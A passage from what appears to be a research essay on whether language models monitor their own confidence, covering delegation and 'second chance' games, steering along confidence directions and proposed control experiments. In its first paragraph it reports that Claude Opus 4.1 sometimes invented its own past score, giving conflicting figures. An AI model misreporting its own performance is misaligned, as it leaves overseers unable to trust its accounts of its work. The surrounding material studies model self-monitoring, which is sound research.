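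Several models also misused cues, delegating more often when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. When free to explain its choices, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes invented its own past score, giving it as 22% in one explanation and 64% in another. In most cases, the models' answer probabilities were more closely related to whether they delegated than to their stated confidence, which supports Ackerman's decision not to rely on self-report.

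The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told that its answer was wrong, but not what the answer was. To give a different one, it has to work out what it would have said. For comparison, Ackerman also ran the test telling models only that their answer had been lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, though at best about half as often as they should have. Some might have done this by choosing implausible options or answering more randomly. Ackerman could rule out such strategies on both question sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

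These games involve single answers, not revisions within a trace. A version for reasoning models could interrupt a trace at each proposed answer and offer the model two arbitrary letters, one to keep the answer and one to hand the question to a teammate. The model would practise with feedback in one subject, then play without feedback in another. As a control, a second group of models would practise with feedback unrelated to their answers. If the model handed over the same question equally often after right and wrong answers, or chose sensibly only in the subject it had practised, that would count against monitoring.

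### Whether using one's own activations is monitoring

A sceptic can object that even a clear advantage over outside readers would be little proof of monitoring, because everything a network does depends on its own activations. When a model works out 18 × 5, it uses information that no other model has, and nobody calls that monitoring. So a model might delegate a question only because its answer is weaker than another response, just as an infant with a faint memory might give up a search early without monitoring anything.

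Ackerman acknowledges that possible answers compete with the option to delegate in the Delegate Game, and tried a variant to prevent this. The model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, then saw the question again if it chose to answer. Most of the models tested still delegated more when their earlier answer probabilities were spread out, but the effect was smaller.

This is a fairly good reply, because there was no answer for the decision to compete with. To choose sensibly, the model had to use the strength of a possible answer to make a different choice, a step missing from Nagel's example of blurred vision. But the reply answers only part of the objection. The games compare different questions, so the model may have been responding to a kind of difficulty that Ackerman's controls missed. The reply would be stronger if the model also distinguished sound from faulty attempts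 at the same question.

### Rewarding doubt

If a model already has a usable confidence signal, it should readily learn to check when its confidence is low. Researchers could train three copies of a model to check equally often, rewarding the first for checking at random, the second for checking where its own confidence was low, and the third for checking where another model, reading the same traces, had low confidence. The third copy is what psychologists call a yoked control, because its rewards follow a real signal from another model. If the second copy learned its rule no better than the third, it would probably be relying on the question or the text, which would count against monitoring.

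*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) offers a partial result. Training a model to judge its own solutions made it better at noticing and correcting errors in the middle of its reasoning than both the original model and one trained only to produce solutions. However, the trained model could also assess other models' solutions, which suggests that it had at least partly learned to read more critically.

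Such training shows what a model can learn. To find out what ordinary training has taught it, researchers could save copies of a model throughout training with an outcome reward and measure how closely each copy's revising follows its confidence among attempts at the same question. Cheng and colleagues suggest a similar study of whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link between their confidence direction and stopping. The natural control is a copy trained to imitate traces of the same length. If accuracy and the number of revisions rose but the link between confidence and revising did not strengthen, the model would have learned to revise more without learning when to revise.

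### Steering within the natural range

Steering can push a model into states it would never reach on its own. A safer test would measure how much the activation along a confidence direction varies among attempts at the same question, then change it only within that range. For comparison, the experimenters would add random vectors of the same length. If changes within the natural range had no effect on revising, the large effects of stronger steering would matter little for understanding ordinary reasoning.

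This is worth trying because natural variation in activation along the confidence direction correlated with stopping in Cheng and colleagues' models, even in traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, the correlation was 0.36 in Olmo and 0.58 in Qwen.

Mediation analysis could then help separate a confidence signal from response competition. Suppose lowering confidence raises the rate of revising by 10 percentage points, but by only 3 points when researchers hold the strength of the ordinary next words fixed. Competition would account for about 7 of the 10 points, and some other evaluation for the remaining 3. If the whole effect disappeared under that control, there would be no reason to suppose a separate confidence signal.

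The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues shows how rough such divisions can be. The effects they attributed to their two routes, plus the effect they attributed to neither, come to about 133% of the total because, as they note, effects on the scale they used are not additive. Their figure of 67% for the main route is therefore not a share of a whole.

A more direct method is to copy the confidence value from one attempt into another at the same question, leaving the text unchanged. The copied value would be one the model had produced naturally. The experimenters would take it from faulty attempts that a capable outside reader had judged sound, so that it could not merely reflect a visible error. As a control, they would copy values from other sound attempts. If the model stopped to check a sound calculation more often after receiving a value from a faulty attempt than after receiving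 one from a sound attempt, habit, the question and the text could not explain the difference.
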